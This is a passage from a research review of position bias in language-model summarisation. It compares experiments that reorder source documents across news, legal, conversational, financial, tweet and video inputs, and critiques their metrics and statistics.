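The share of important material that Kryściński and colleagues' readers found in each third of a CNN/DailyMail article allows a rough outside check. If that material is spread evenly within each third, its average position is about 0.35, slightly later than the references (0.32) and earlier than the models (0.36 to 0.42). Qwen is closest to the readers' choices, while Mistral is further from them than the references are. The readers marked only 100 articles, and the true average is probably a little earlier than 0.35 because important sentences cluster at the very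 top. The check does not support the idea that models in general choose better than editors.

### Two articles in either order

To separate position from content, Rahimi and colleagues joined two unrelated articles from the same dataset, asked each model to summarise the key point of each one, and then repeated the request with the articles swapped. They used 500 examples per dataset. The table shows how the number of source sentences traced to the same article changed when it moved from first place to second.

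| Model | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | +0.74 | +0.60 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Llama-3.2 | −0.35 | +0.20 | −0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.84 | +0.76 | +0.59 |
| Phi-3 | +0.47 | +0.12 (not significant) | +0.39 |
| Qwen-2.5 | +0.38 | +0.23 | +0.33 |

In 11 of the 15 tests, the model drew on significantly more sentences from an article when it came second. Llama favoured the first article in two tests, and there was no significant difference in the other two. The models therefore usually showed a mild recency effect, the opposite of the decline on PoliSum.

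Rahimi and colleagues call these effects modest, which is true when they are counted in sentences but less so as percentages. Mistral's increase of 0.84 sentences on CNN/DailyMail, from 4.58 to 5.42, is 18%, and Llama's loss on SAMSum is about a quarter. The importance of the articles cannot explain the effects, because the articles were unrelated and only their order changed. The prompt also asked for the key point of each article, which made it hard for a model to neglect either one. A prompt that simply asked for a summary of the text might have produced larger differences.

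The count records source sentences, and a vague summary sentence can resemble more of them than a precise one. An extra 0.84 source sentences therefore need not mean more information from that article.

Within each article, the models nearly always chose sentences from the same places, whichever article came first. Of 30 tests comparing the average position of the chosen sentences, 27 found no significant difference. Three exceptions are about what chance would produce, since one test in twenty comes out significant when there is no real difference. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that models select content by its importance, regardless of where it appears in the whole input.

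The test can't support so strong a conclusion, because it never changed the order of sentences within an article. A summariser that copied the first three sentences of each article would choose the same places in both orders and pass all 30 tests. The result does show that the order of two articles affects how much a model takes from each but has little effect on which parts it takes.

### Scientific papers, government reports and sets of news articles

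Rahimi and colleagues found that, for longer texts, the type of document matters more than its length. The table gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for the gap between each model and the references, on 200 texts of each type.

| Model | ArXiv papers | Government reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.123 | 0.017 (not significant) |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.046 | 0.005 (not significant) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.119 | 0.077 |
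| Phi-3 | 0.019 (not significant) | 0.027 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.026 (not significant) | 0.033 |

Longer texts and smaller models did not reliably make the bias worse. GPT-3.5 was the furthest from human choices on scientific papers (about 9,000 tokens) but among the closest on government reports (about 11,000 tokens). Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, matched the references best on papers.

*Not Lost After All* reports results on scientific papers that are hard to reconcile with its title. Mistral took 38% of its content from the first of five sections, compared with 27% for the reference summaries. In an appendix, Rahimi and colleagues attribute the larger gaps on ArXiv to models systematically selecting too little from the middle sections. This is the same U-shaped pattern, found here with a tracing method that doesn't rely on shared words.

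Their evidence against the pattern comes mostly from Multi-News, where positions are measured across all the input articles joined together. For four of the five models, the median position of the source sentences was between 0.436 and 0.471, close to that of the reference summaries. But a median near the centre is weak evidence that a model used the middle articles.

The stronger evidence is that models used largely the same articles as the references. The overlap between the two sets of articles, counted as the articles in both divided by the articles in either, averaged 0.77 to 0.92. Three features of the test make this high figure easier to reach:

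- The prompt told the model to summarise each article, so covering all of them was part of the instruction.
- The 157 sets had from one to nine articles, and with a single article the overlap is almost bound to be perfect.
- Reports of one event repeat each other, so the cross-encoder can link a summary sentence to several articles, whichever one the model used.

Mistral was again the exception, with a median of 0.381 against 0.537 for its references, which suggests a lean towards early articles. But the reference averages differ between models, so the models' results cannot all cover the same article sets. Mistral's gap was eight times as large as Llama's but less statistically significant, probably because it rests on far fewer summaries.

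### Legal opinions and the arguments in them

Legal opinions are a harder test than news because the important sentences are few and scattered. *ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on long legal opinions and scientific articles. Annotators of the legal dataset, CANLII, marked every sentence that states an issue, a reason or a conclusion. These sentences make up only 7.7% of the opinions but 66.5% of the human summaries. In the 40 scientific articles, all on computer graphics, sentences with arguments make up 74% of the text.

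The method scores coverage of arguments instead of matching whole texts:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, splits each important argument into single facts.
2. A second model call checks whether the summary contains each fact, and labels it as covered, missing or wrong.
3. The share of covered facts gives a score for the argument, and the average over all arguments gives the score for the summary.

On the full set of 1,049 opinions, the human summaries scored 0.98 and the best model scored 0.73. The models left out 28 to 47% of the facts but misreported only 3 to 6%. On the scientific articles, the best model matched the human summaries at 0.81.

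Elaraby and Litman then located the sentences the models had drawn from, using the same word-matching procedure as Ravaut and colleagues. All eight models drew more from the beginning and end of a document than from the middle. This was clearest for the legal opinions, where the human summaries followed no fixed pattern. For the scientific articles, the reference summaries had a pattern similar to the models', which would explain why the bias does little harm there.

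The scores weakly support this reading. In the legal opinions, summaries tended to score lower when the important arguments came later on average, with correlations of −0.14 to −0.21 depending on the model. These correlations account for at most 5% of the variation in scores between summaries. In the scientific articles, the correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.17 and were mostly not significant.

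Coverage depends on the kind of argument as well as its position. Models covered conclusions better than issues or reasons, even when Elaraby and Litman looked only at opinions whose arguments lay mostly in the first or last fifth. A preference for conclusions could lead models to draw more from the end of an opinion without any position bias, so the U-shape on legal texts probably comes from both this preference and position bias.

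### Conversations

Conversations don't follow the inverted pyramid of news writing, and people often settle the main point halfway through or at the end. *PoSum-Bench*, by Sun and colleagues, covers 2,773 conversations in English and French, from Twitter exchanges of about 100 words to council meetings of over 10,000. Its method needs no reference summaries. It identifies the sentences that a summary left out, meaning those whose closest match in the summary is unusually weak for that conversation. The summary is classed as lead-biased if the omitted sentences are mostly near the end, and as recency-biased if they are mostly near the beginning.

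The table shows the percentage of English conversations in each category, excluding neutral ones. The copied extracts are a control with a known bias.

| Summaries | Short: leading | Short: recency | Long: leading | Long: recency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open models (range) | 37–47 | 23–32 | 47–55 | 45–53 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 29 | 47 | 53 |
| Copy of the first 15% | 69 | 19 | 65 | 35 |
| Copy of the last 15% | 29 | 61 | 36 | 64 |

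On short conversations, averaging 667 tokens, all the models leaned towards the beginning, and GPT-4o did so almost as often as an extract that contained only the beginning. On long conversations, averaging about 20,500 tokens, the models split nearly evenly.

Sun and colleagues also reported that the bias shrinks with length, from about 1.4 on short conversations to 0.03 on long ones. They warn that poor coverage of long conversations might hide a positional preference. A simpler explanation is the formula, which takes a weighted average over the omitted sentences, with weights that already add up to 1, and then divides again by the number of those sentences. A long conversation has many more omitted sentences, so its score is small whatever the summary contains. Even the score of the extract copied from the first 35% of the text, which is as biased as a summary can be, fell from 1.55 to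 0.09.

A second weakness is that the weights grow exponentially with sentence length, so an omitted sentence of 20 words counts about 150 times as much as one of 15. In many conversations, a single long sentence must determine the direction. The percentages are still meaningful on average, because the controls have the correct direction, but the even split on long conversations may be partly noise.

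In French, by contrast, nine of the ten open models showed recency bias in more than half of the cases. All the French texts are calls to the Paris transport authority, and callers usually get their answer near the end. The difference may therefore have more to do with call centres than with French. The benchmark has no human summaries for comparison, so it cannot distinguish a model's habit of favouring the end from a sensible focus on where the answer is.

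### Shuffled financial reports

Shuffling a long text does less damage when its paragraphs make sense alone, as they often do in company filings. In *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization*, Cao, Raman and colleagues (2024) had Claude 2 and GPT-4 summarise a section from each of 1,000 annual reports by American companies. In this section, which averages about 17,000 words, managers discuss the year's results, normally starting with an overview. The researchers then shuffled the paragraphs and ran the models again, so that the text no longer opened with the overview.

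Both models drew mainly on the beginning of the original reports. More than 60% of the content traced in GPT-4's summaries came from the first 20% of the report, and less than 10% came from the middle. These curves alone don't show whether the models chose content for its importance or its position.

Claude 2 drew evenly on all parts of the shuffled text. When Cao and colleagues traced its choices back to the original report, they clustered near the beginning again, so Claude 2 was evidently finding the overview paragraphs wherever they had been moved. GPT-4 still favoured the beginning of the shuffled text, although that was now an arbitrary selection of paragraphs. Claude 2's preference for the beginning of the original reports was therefore justified by content, while GPT-4's was at least partly a position bias.

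Cao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on only 100 shuffled reports because of the cost. They located sources only for summary sentences that closely matched one report sentence or a combination of two. After shuffling, these made up 37% of GPT-4's sentences and 54 to 62% of Claude 2's, and the source positions of the rest are unknown.

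## What happens when the same documents are reordered

An order-swap experiment gives a model the same documents in different orders, so a document's length, style and importance cannot explain a change in its share of the summary. Unlike the shuffling in the PoliSum test, a swap holds these features constant within every set of documents. It also needs no human-written reference summaries, because the summary produced from one order is the control for the summary produced from another.

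A complete test covers every order. Three documents have six orders, which put each document first twice, second twice and last twice. Ten documents have more than 3.6 million orders, so researchers with larger sets try only a few. Rotation is one option that needs few runs. For four documents, the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC put each document in each position once. But B comes straight after A in three of those four orders, so rotation can't fully separate the effect of a document's position from the effect of the document before it.

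Models usually pick their words partly at random, so two runs on identical input can also differ. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), a study of models that read both text and images, corrects for this. It takes the rate at which a model's answer changes across different orders and subtracts the rate at which it changes when the same order is run again:

$$\Delta_{\text{order}} = \text{FlipRate}_{\text{different orders}} - \text{FlipRate}_{\text{same order}}$$

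This correction requires more than one summary per order. With only one, the random differences average out over enough sets of documents, but they may not over a few dozen.

### Citations in AI search answers

An AI search engine puts the pages it retrieves into a model's prompt, and the model writes an answer that cites them. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answer 129 everyday questions. The model ran its own web searches, and each search returned five pages. It cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at the top of a list and 42.8% of those that first appeared at the bottom.

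Search engines put more relevant pages first, and a good answer should cite those more often, so this gap doesn't measure position bias. Selvam and Ghosh looked for pairs of pages from the same search that supported the same fact, so that the model could reasonably have cited either one. They swapped the two pages, kept the rest of the conversation unchanged and had the model write the final answer again. Across 113 pairs, the model was 7.9 points more likely to cite a page when it appeared above the other page than below it (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 14.9), but the result was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. In a second test with 56 pairs, the estimated effect was exactly zero, with an interval of ±5.4 points.

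At first, longer moves seemed to have a larger effect. The effect was 30 points for ten pairs that swapped between the top and the bottom of the list. The second test included nine such pairs and showed no effect.

Selvam and Ghosh also generated 120 answers again without changing anything. In 15% of them, the model switched between citing the page and not citing it, and they estimate that this randomness accounts for 45% of the variation in single-run effects. Their main design had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 8.5 points, so it could easily have missed an effect of four or five points. The results rule out a bias close to 42 points for pages of equal merit, but a small bias remains possible.

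A model may also cite a page that it hardly used, or use one that it doesn't cite. The choice of outcome matters even among citation studies. Selvam and Ghosh contrast their result with a 2026 experiment by Vishwakarma and colleagues, in which position and relevance largely determined which of two constructed sources a model cited first. Order could affect which source a model cites first but have little or no effect on whether it cites a page at all.

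### Moving one relevant document

Ravaut and colleagues ran an early controlled test on summaries, using 329 sets of seven scientific abstracts from Multi-XScience and 219 sets of five articles from Multi-News. In each set they kept one relevant document and replaced the others with documents from an unrelated set. They labelled each document relevant or irrelevant, told the model to summarise only the relevant one, and moved that document through every position.

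All five quality scores dropped noticeably when the relevant document was neither first nor last. The models differed in which end they favoured:

- Flan-UL2 did best with the document at the end.
- Xgen-7B and Mistral-7B did best with it at the beginning.
- The Llama-2 models and GPT-3.5 did well at both ends.

When GPT-3.5 rated the Multi-News summaries, coherence and overall quality stayed high wherever the relevant document was placed. Informativeness and attributability (whether the source supports the summary) followed a U-shape, with lower ratings when the document was in the middle. A reader who saw only the summary would therefore have had no sign that it was worse.

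This test is closer to searching than to ordinary summarising. The model has to find a labelled document and ignore the rest, as in the question-answering tests of *Lost in the Middle*, without weighing several useful documents against one another. Some scores also fell below a random baseline that paired summaries with the wrong inputs. A model that ignored the relevant document should score about as well as that baseline, so the lowest points on these curves probably reflect the metrics as much as the models.

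In their second experiment, Ravaut and colleagues left the first and last documents in place and replaced the documents between them with unrelated ones. They also ran the models on the first and last documents alone. The table gives each model's average performance over the five scores, as a percentage of its performance with all the original documents.

| Model | Multi-XScience: first and last only | Multi-XScience: five unrelated between | Multi-News: first and last only | Multi-News: three unrelated between |
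|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4 | 92.4 | 91.3 | 78.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 98.5 | 98.1 | 93.9 | 86.1 |
| Xgen-7B | 99.8 | 88.9 | 92.7 | 79.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.8 | 90.6 | 100.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 96.4 | 95.6 | 92.8 | 89.8 |

Ravaut and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the middle of their input. The table supports this for some models on Multi-XScience, but not on Multi-News. A model that ignored the middle would score as well with unrelated articles in that position as with none. On Multi-News the unrelated articles lowered every model's score by between 3 and 20 points, so the models were evidently not ignoring them.

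Repetition among the documents could also explain the small loss from dropping the middle ones. Wolhandler and colleagues found that one or two articles cover most of a Multi-News summary, so two out of five should be nearly enough whatever a model does with the others. The averages also make the models look better because they include BERTScore, which hardly changes. Llama-2-7B's 78.1% on Multi-News combines 98% on BERTScore with 70% on ROUGE-2 and 65% on A3CU. The experiment did not test the reverse arrangement, with the original documents in the middle and unrelated ones at the ends, which would have shown whether the ends matter more.

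### Three articles in all six orders

Jing Ma of the University of Zurich tested a more realistic case in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*. Ma collected 120 articles about abortion from six American news outlets, judged the stance of each from its text, and grouped them into 40 sets of three. Each set had one article supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral report, all of similar length. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was instructed to represent all sides fairly and wrote an overview of 150 to 220 words for each of the six possible orders of each set.

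Ma compared every summary with each of its three source articles. The table shows how much a source's BERTScore changed with its place in the input.

| Stance of the article | First minus second place | First minus third place | Second minus third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports abortion rights | 0.038 | 0.028 | −0.010 |
| Neutral | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.001 |
| Opposes abortion rights | 0.024 | 0.021 | −0.003 |

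Articles of all three stances resembled the summary more when they came first. The differences between second and third place were not significant, whereas on PoliSum similarity declined steadily with position. Position accounted for about 7% of the variation in BERTScore for the supportive and neutral articles and about 4% for the opposing ones.

ROUGE-L and SummaC showed no significant effect of position. Ma attributes this to rewriting, since a model that takes its framing from the first article rarely copies its sentences. The statistical test may also have been too weak. It treated the 240 scores for each stance as independent, although they came from 40 articles scored six times each, so the large differences between articles counted as noise. A test that compared scores within each article would have been more sensitive, and might have confirmed the trend in ROUGE-L for the supportive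 articles, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055 after correction).

It is hard to say how much a gap of 0.03 matters to a reader. BERTScore gives partial credit to any two texts on the same subject, so good and bad matches get similar scores. But a gap this size could come from either a few borrowed phrases or a slanted account, and Ma didn't track which facts or arguments appeared in the summaries. The experiment also covers only one model, one topic and one summary per order.

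### Tweets grouped by dialect

Order can affect groups of people when the documents come from different communities. Olabisi and Agrawal (2024), in *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, used DivSumm, a dataset of 25 topics with 90 tweets each. For every topic, 30 tweets are in African-American English, 30 in what the dataset calls Hispanic-aligned language and 30 in White-aligned language. Seven abstractive models summarised each topic in five sentences.

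The dataset presents the tweets in a mixed order, and annotators who worked from that order wrote summaries that shared about as many words with late tweets as with early ones. This is better evidence about human summarisers than the PoliSum references, whose editors never saw the shuffled order, but it covers only 25 topics, with two summaries for each, in a single order.

The models' summaries of the mixed tweets showed no notable position bias either. Olabisi and Agrawal then sorted the tweets by dialect and rotated the three groups so that each appeared once in each position. Three of the seven models, BART and the longer-input models LED and PRIMERA, now strongly favoured the beginning. Their summaries had up to three times as much word overlap with the beginning of the input as with later parts. The bias was weak in T5, PEGASUS and GPT-3.5.

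Olabisi and Agrawal also measured how similar each summary was in meaning to the tweets of each group. Because of the rotation, averaging their figures over the three dialects cancels any difference between the dialects and leaves the effect of place:

| Model | Group in first place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| LED | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| T5 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
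| PEGASUS | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| PRIMERA | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

Six models show the same drop after the first position that Ma found with Gemini, and only Claude 3 Opus does not. Truncation may contribute to BART's result, since 90 tweets probably exceed its context window, but LED and PRIMERA can read inputs of that length in full.

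A model that draws evenly from all positions can still consistently favour one group. Claude's summaries were closest to the White-aligned tweets in all three orders and in the mixed order, by 0.05 to 0.06 over the least represented group. Averaged over all seven models, the gap between the best and worst represented groups was 0.14 with the White-aligned tweets first, 0.09 with the African-American English tweets first, 0.11 with the Hispanic-aligned tweets first and 0.04 with the tweets mixed.

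Models appear to favour the beginning of a sorted input but not of a mixed one, which is puzzling. Olabisi and Agrawal suggest that models favour early text only when it is linguistically similar. The models may instead rely on a few early tweets in both cases. In a sorted input, those tweets share vocabulary and spelling with the rest of the first group, so the summary resembles that whole group. In a mixed input, the similar tweets are spread across all 90 positions, so the resemblance no longer shows up as a position effect. On either explanation, the first group is better represented in the summary when the input is sorted.

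Summary quality stayed about the same in every order, so an investigator who checked only standard quality scores would have missed the change in who was represented.

### Experiments that found little or no effect

Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization*, tested what happens to summarisers when a search system selects their documents. They used five datasets covering news, scientific papers and medical reviews, and most of the models, including PRIMERA and PEGASUS, had been trained on the dataset they were tested on. The summarisers were insensitive to the order of the documents and to duplicates, but highly sensitive to irrelevant documents. PRIMERA's average ROUGE score on Multi-News, for example, fell from 31.7 to 24.3 when a keyword search supplied many irrelevant articles.

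Their setup gave each document an equal share of the model's window, so the last document was never cut off entirely. That removes one source of order effects found in other work. But they scored the summaries against human references, so a model could switch from one article to another that covers the same story without lowering its score.

Giorgi and colleagues' baselines show that the choice of document may matter little. On Multi-XScience, copying the document with the most words in common with the reference scored only 0.8 points below the best summariser (18.3). On Multi-News the gap was 4.1 points. They also warn that a weak summariser can seem robust because it uses little of its input. For example, without training on Multi-News, PRIMERA lost almost nothing when the search supplied worse documents, but it scored only 23.6 to begin with.

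The same model can therefore get different results in different kinds of test. PRIMERA was insensitive to order in Giorgi and colleagues' experiments but among the most biased models in Olabisi and Agrawal's. Olabisi and Agrawal grouped the source documents and compared the summaries with them, so they could detect a shift that scores against reference summaries would miss.

In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang and colleagues found that document order had no significant effect on newer models' summaries, either in quality scores or on five measures of political fairness. They built a dataset of news events, each with complete articles from publishers rated left, centre and right, totalling under 5,000 words. Thirteen models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families summarised each event's articles in four orders, one random and three meant to create a lead bias. Since order made no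 significant difference, the researchers averaged the four runs for most of their analysis.

Differences between model sizes were also small, and the largest model was rarely the best. The table shows the scores for the random order. AlignScore measures how well the sources support the summary.

| Family | ROUGE-L: smallest | ROUGE-L: mid-sized | ROUGE-L: largest | AlignScore: smallest | AlignScore: mid-sized | AlignScore: largest |
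|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 12 and 27 billion parameters) | 0.156 | 0.168 | 0.168 | 0.415 | 0.450 | 0.436 |
| Llama 3 (1, 3 and 70 billion) | 0.154 | 0.165 | 0.160 | 0.357 | 0.398 | 0.455 |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5, 7 and 72 billion) | 0.145 | 0.158 | 0.146 | 0.364 | 0.473 | 0.429 |

Mid-sized models also did best on the fairness measures overall. No model family showed an order effect, so the experiment gives no reason to expect larger models to be more or less prone to position bias.

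The measures were not well suited to detecting an effect of document order. Huang and colleagues had no human summaries, so they scored each summary against its source documents and reported a single figure per model. If that figure is an average over the documents, a shift from one document to another cancels out. For example, if the first of three articles gains 0.03 in similarity to the summary when it moves to the front, and the other two lose 0.015 each, the average stays the same. The fairness measures have a similar limitation. One of them labels every summary sentence as left, centre or right and compares the shares, but two articles about the same vote can supply sentences with the same label. The result is good evidence that order didn't change the political balance of these summaries, but weaker evidence that it didn't change which articles the models used.

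### Several videos in one prompt

*A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* extends the method from text to video. It covers nine models that accept video, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each prompt contains two or four short videos, and the model writes a separate summary of each one. The 708 videos show cooking, household tasks, leisure activities and news, and they are rotated so that each video appears in every position once.

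For most topics, the basic score, Coverage, is the share of a reference's sentences that GPT-5.1 judges the summary to convey. News references average only about one sentence, so Coverage for news is the share of the reference's words that appear in matching word sequences.

Two further measures describe how Coverage depends on place. Directional positional bias (DPB) gives each place a weight from −1 for the first to +1 for the last. With *C*ₚ as the coverage of the video in place *p* and *P* as the number of videos,

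$$\text{DPB} = \frac{\sum_p \alpha_p C_p}{\sum_p C_p}, \qquad \alpha_p = \frac{2p - P - 1}{P - 1}$$

A negative value means that earlier videos get better coverage. The middle-edge gap (MEG) applies to four videos and compares the two in the middle with the two at the ends:

$$\text{MEG} = \frac{C_2 + C_3}{2} - \frac{C_1 + C_4}{2}$$

The results of one open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on short videos of household tasks show why both are necessary:

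| Place of the video | Average words in its summary | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| First | 66.9 | 0.439 |
| Second | 66.6 | 0.412 |
| Third | 67.1 | 0.405 |
| Fourth | 69.7 | 0.429 |

The middle two positions average 0.408 and the outer two 0.434, so the MEG is about −2.6 percentage points. The DPB is close to zero because the losses in the middle don't favour either end. The middle summaries are as long as the first one, so the model did not run out of room for them. Asking for two sentences per video instead of four changed the middle weakness only slightly, from −2.45 points to −2.29.

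The MEG was negative in 38 of the 54 tests with four videos, and ranged from −4.95 to +3.07 points across all 54. Most of the open models were weaker in the middle, though usually by only a point or two. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the MEG was negative in five of twelve tests, which gives no sign of a U-shaped pattern.

The largest effects appeared with two videos, but their direction depended on the model. On short household videos, GPT-5.4 covered the first video better (DPB −15.0%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro covered the second better (+17.9%). GPT-5.4's summaries of second videos were often vaguer. One mentioned a pit stop or loose tyres where the reference described people changing tyres. The benchmark therefore comes with a warning against treating a small DPB as a success, since a model that is vague about every video would also get one.

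These large values may be partly chance. Each test uses 27 groups of videos, which gives 54 runs for a pair. The references for most topics have three or four sentences, so covering one more sentence changes a video's score by about 0.3. If the DPB of single runs varied by 30 points, the average of 54 runs would vary by about four points from sampling alone, and a few values near 10 across dozens of tests would not be surprising. Qwen3-VL-8B's strong bias toward the second of two household videos (+8.1%) almost vanished with four videos (−0.4%), as we would expect if much of it was noise.

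### Why the results differ

Experiments that compare a summary with each source in turn have usually found an effect of order, while those that use a score against references or a single overall figure have usually found none. Ma's results also differ between metrics that capture meaning and those that depend on wording. Comparing a summary with each source shows whether order changes whose material it contains, while scoring it against references shows whether order makes it worse. When documents overlap, reordering them can change which sources the summary draws on without making it worse.

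Overlap between the documents also limits how much order can matter. Order has large effects when only one document contains the needed information. *Lost at the End* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images using ten retrieved passages. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 45.2% of the time with the relevant passage first, 32.3% with it in the middle and 28.6% with it last. Across six combinations of model and dataset, accuracy was 16 to 26 points higher with the relevant passage first than last. In Selvam and Ghosh's pairs, both pages supported the same fact, and swapping them had an average effect of at most eight points.

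*Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 4 on documents that contradicted each other, and the model favoured the first document in all ten prompt conditions. The strength of the preference varied about fivefold, from 0.172 to 0.884 nats, a logarithmic unit in which these values correspond to factors of roughly 1.2 and 2.4. Small changes in wording, such as "is the system" becoming "represents our system", caused all of this variation. An experiment with a single prompt can therefore establish the direction of an order effect more reliably than its size.

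The length and form of the summary may affect position bias because they determine how much a model has to leave out. Ma's model condensed three articles of up to 1,600 words each into about 200 words, and the models on DivSumm condensed 90 tweets into five sentences, so both tasks forced a choice between sources. By contrast, the video prompts required a summary of every video, and when Rahimi and colleagues swapped pairs of unrelated articles, their prompt asked for the key point of each. Such instructions make it harder for a model to neglect a document, and the effects in both tests were modest, with no consistent preference for the beginning. This explanation is plausible, but the studies differ in other ways too, and no experiment has yet varied the form of the summary while keeping the documents and models the same.

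Newer models are less biased in some comparisons. Claude 3 Opus showed almost no order effect on the tweets for which BART and PRIMERA showed one. In *Stable-RAG* (2026), a study of question answering with retrieved documents, smaller Qwen3 models were more sensitive to order than larger ones. But sensitivity to order has not disappeared in larger or newer models. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) gave recent models many items to process at once and varied the positions of items with different labels. Every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 points between its best and worst arrangement, and for Llama 4 Maverick and one version of Gemma 4 the difference was around 90. Comparing the best and worst of several arrangements exaggerates what a user would normally see, but the gaps were larger than those caused by choosing different items. The task resembles counting more than summarising,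 so the results suggest that order may also affect current models' summaries but don't measure that effect.

Small samples can distort the results in either direction. Forty article sets, 25 tweet topics or 27 groups of videos are enough to detect a strong bias but not to rule out a weak one, and they are too few to represent the range of subjects and sources that people ask models to summarise. Averages can also hide bias, since a model that favours the first document on one topic and the last on another may show none on average. *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) ran Llama-3.2-3B on the same inputs in eight random orders and found that a large proportion of individual cases changed with the order. It also cites earlier work that found no single best order across models or tasks. Someone who reads one summary needs to know how much it would have changed under another order, but most summarisation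 experiments report only the average.

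## Which documents are covered and reported accurately

Changing the order of the documents can cause a summary to omit one of them without lowering the summary's overall score. A summary can also misreport a document it includes. Omissions are harder to catch than errors because they leave nothing in the summary to check, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. To test for omissions, they replace one fact in the source with others of the same type, such as a different date, and measure how much this changes the probability that a model assigns to the unchanged summary. The change should be larger if the summary contains the fact. They tried this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries and caution that the result also depends on wording.

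### Ten articles about one event

Omission was a far larger problem than inaccuracy in DiverseSumm, Huang and colleagues' set of news stories with ten articles each. People checked every summary sentence against the articles and noted which of the collected answers each summary contained. GPT-4 and Vicuna could not process ten full articles at once, so they first picked five sentences from each article.

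| Model | Input to the summary | Faithful sentences | Answers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Five sentences per article | 95.6% | 36.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | Five sentences per article | 78.4% | 13.4% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-16K | Full articles | 98.4% | 35.7% |
| LongChat-7B-16K | Full articles | 92.5% | 30.0% |

The best summaries were almost free of errors and still left out nearly two-thirds of the points on which the articles differed.

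GPT-4 rated how well each article supported the summary. For the models with higher faithfulness, these ratings formed a clear U-shape, higher for the first and last articles than for those in the middle. Shortening the input from full articles to extracted sentences did not remove the U-shape.

The less faithful models showed no clear pattern, but as with the small models on PoliSum, their flat curves may only mean that no article supported their summaries well. GPT-4's summaries were also rated too low because they referred to articles by numbers that the evaluator could not see.

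Models covered an answer more often when more of the ten articles contained it. When a model neglects a middle article, the reader therefore mainly loses the details that only that article had. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a similar loss in summaries of public comments on policy questions, where 18 language models tended to under-represent minority views.

### Relevant documents at either end of a large collection

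Models can now take in many more than ten articles. In *Summary of a Haystack*, Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) used a language model to write ten collections, each containing about 100 documents and around 93,000 tokens. They planted specific facts in known documents, each in at least five. The summariser gets a question on one subtopic and must answer in bullet points that cite their sources.

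The scoring has three steps:

1. Give each planted fact 100 points if a bullet point covers it fully, 50 if partly and 0 if not at all.
2. Score the citations of that bullet point with F1, comparing them with the documents that really contain the fact.
3. Multiply the two scores and average over all the facts.

In one of their examples, a fully covered fact has a citation score of 0.29, a partly covered fact has 0.73 and a third fact is missing. The joint score is (100 × 0.29 + 50 × 0.73 + 0)/3 = 21.8.

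For the position test, Laban and colleagues sorted each collection so that the documents relevant to the question came first or last. All three models date from 2024 and have since been replaced.

| Model | Relevant documents first | Relevant documents last | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.8 | 24.1 | 11.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.4 | 28.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.1 | 38.9 | 37.9 |

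GPT-4o scored about 75% higher when the relevant documents were at the end than when they were at the beginning, while Gemini did better with them at the beginning. People who saw only the relevant documents scored 56.1.

Laban and colleagues never put the relevant documents in the middle, though they take the results as confirmation that models get lost there. Every model did better with either sorted order than with random order, so part of the gain may come from having the relevant documents side by side. The joint score also depends heavily on citations. On unsorted collections, GPT-4o averaged 66.1 for coverage and only 16.2 for citations. Position may therefore have affected which documents the model cited more than which facts it included.

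### Faithfulness by document position

Rating how well each article supports a whole summary penalises summaries that combine many sources, so it can't show how accurately a summary reports each source. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by scoring every summary sentence against every document and keeping only the sentence's highest score. The document that gives this score is probably the one the sentence is about.

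Wan and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-3.5, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o, either scientific papers divided into five sections or sets of five or ten documents. They scored the summaries with MiniCheck, a small model trained to judge whether a document supports a statement. Summary sentences about the middle sections or documents were usually less faithful than those about the first and last, most clearly on ArXiv and PubMed papers and on Multi-News. The Mixtral models were more biased towards the beginning. On DiverseSumm, the plot of faithfulness against position was closer to a straight line, which Wan and colleagues attribute partly to a prompt that asked for a synthesis across documents. On the 100-document collections of Laban and colleagues, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did worse on documents in the middle, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on them.

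Taking the highest score doesn't fully separate how accurately a document is reported from how often it is used, because an invented sentence is still assigned to whichever document it most resembles. Suppose a set of summaries contains 20 accurate sentences about the first document and 8 about the middle one, and two invented sentences are assigned to each. The first document scores 20/22, or 91%, and the middle one 8/10, or 80%, although the model was no more likely to misreport one than the other. Part of the dip in accuracy for middle documents could therefore arise because the model uses them less.

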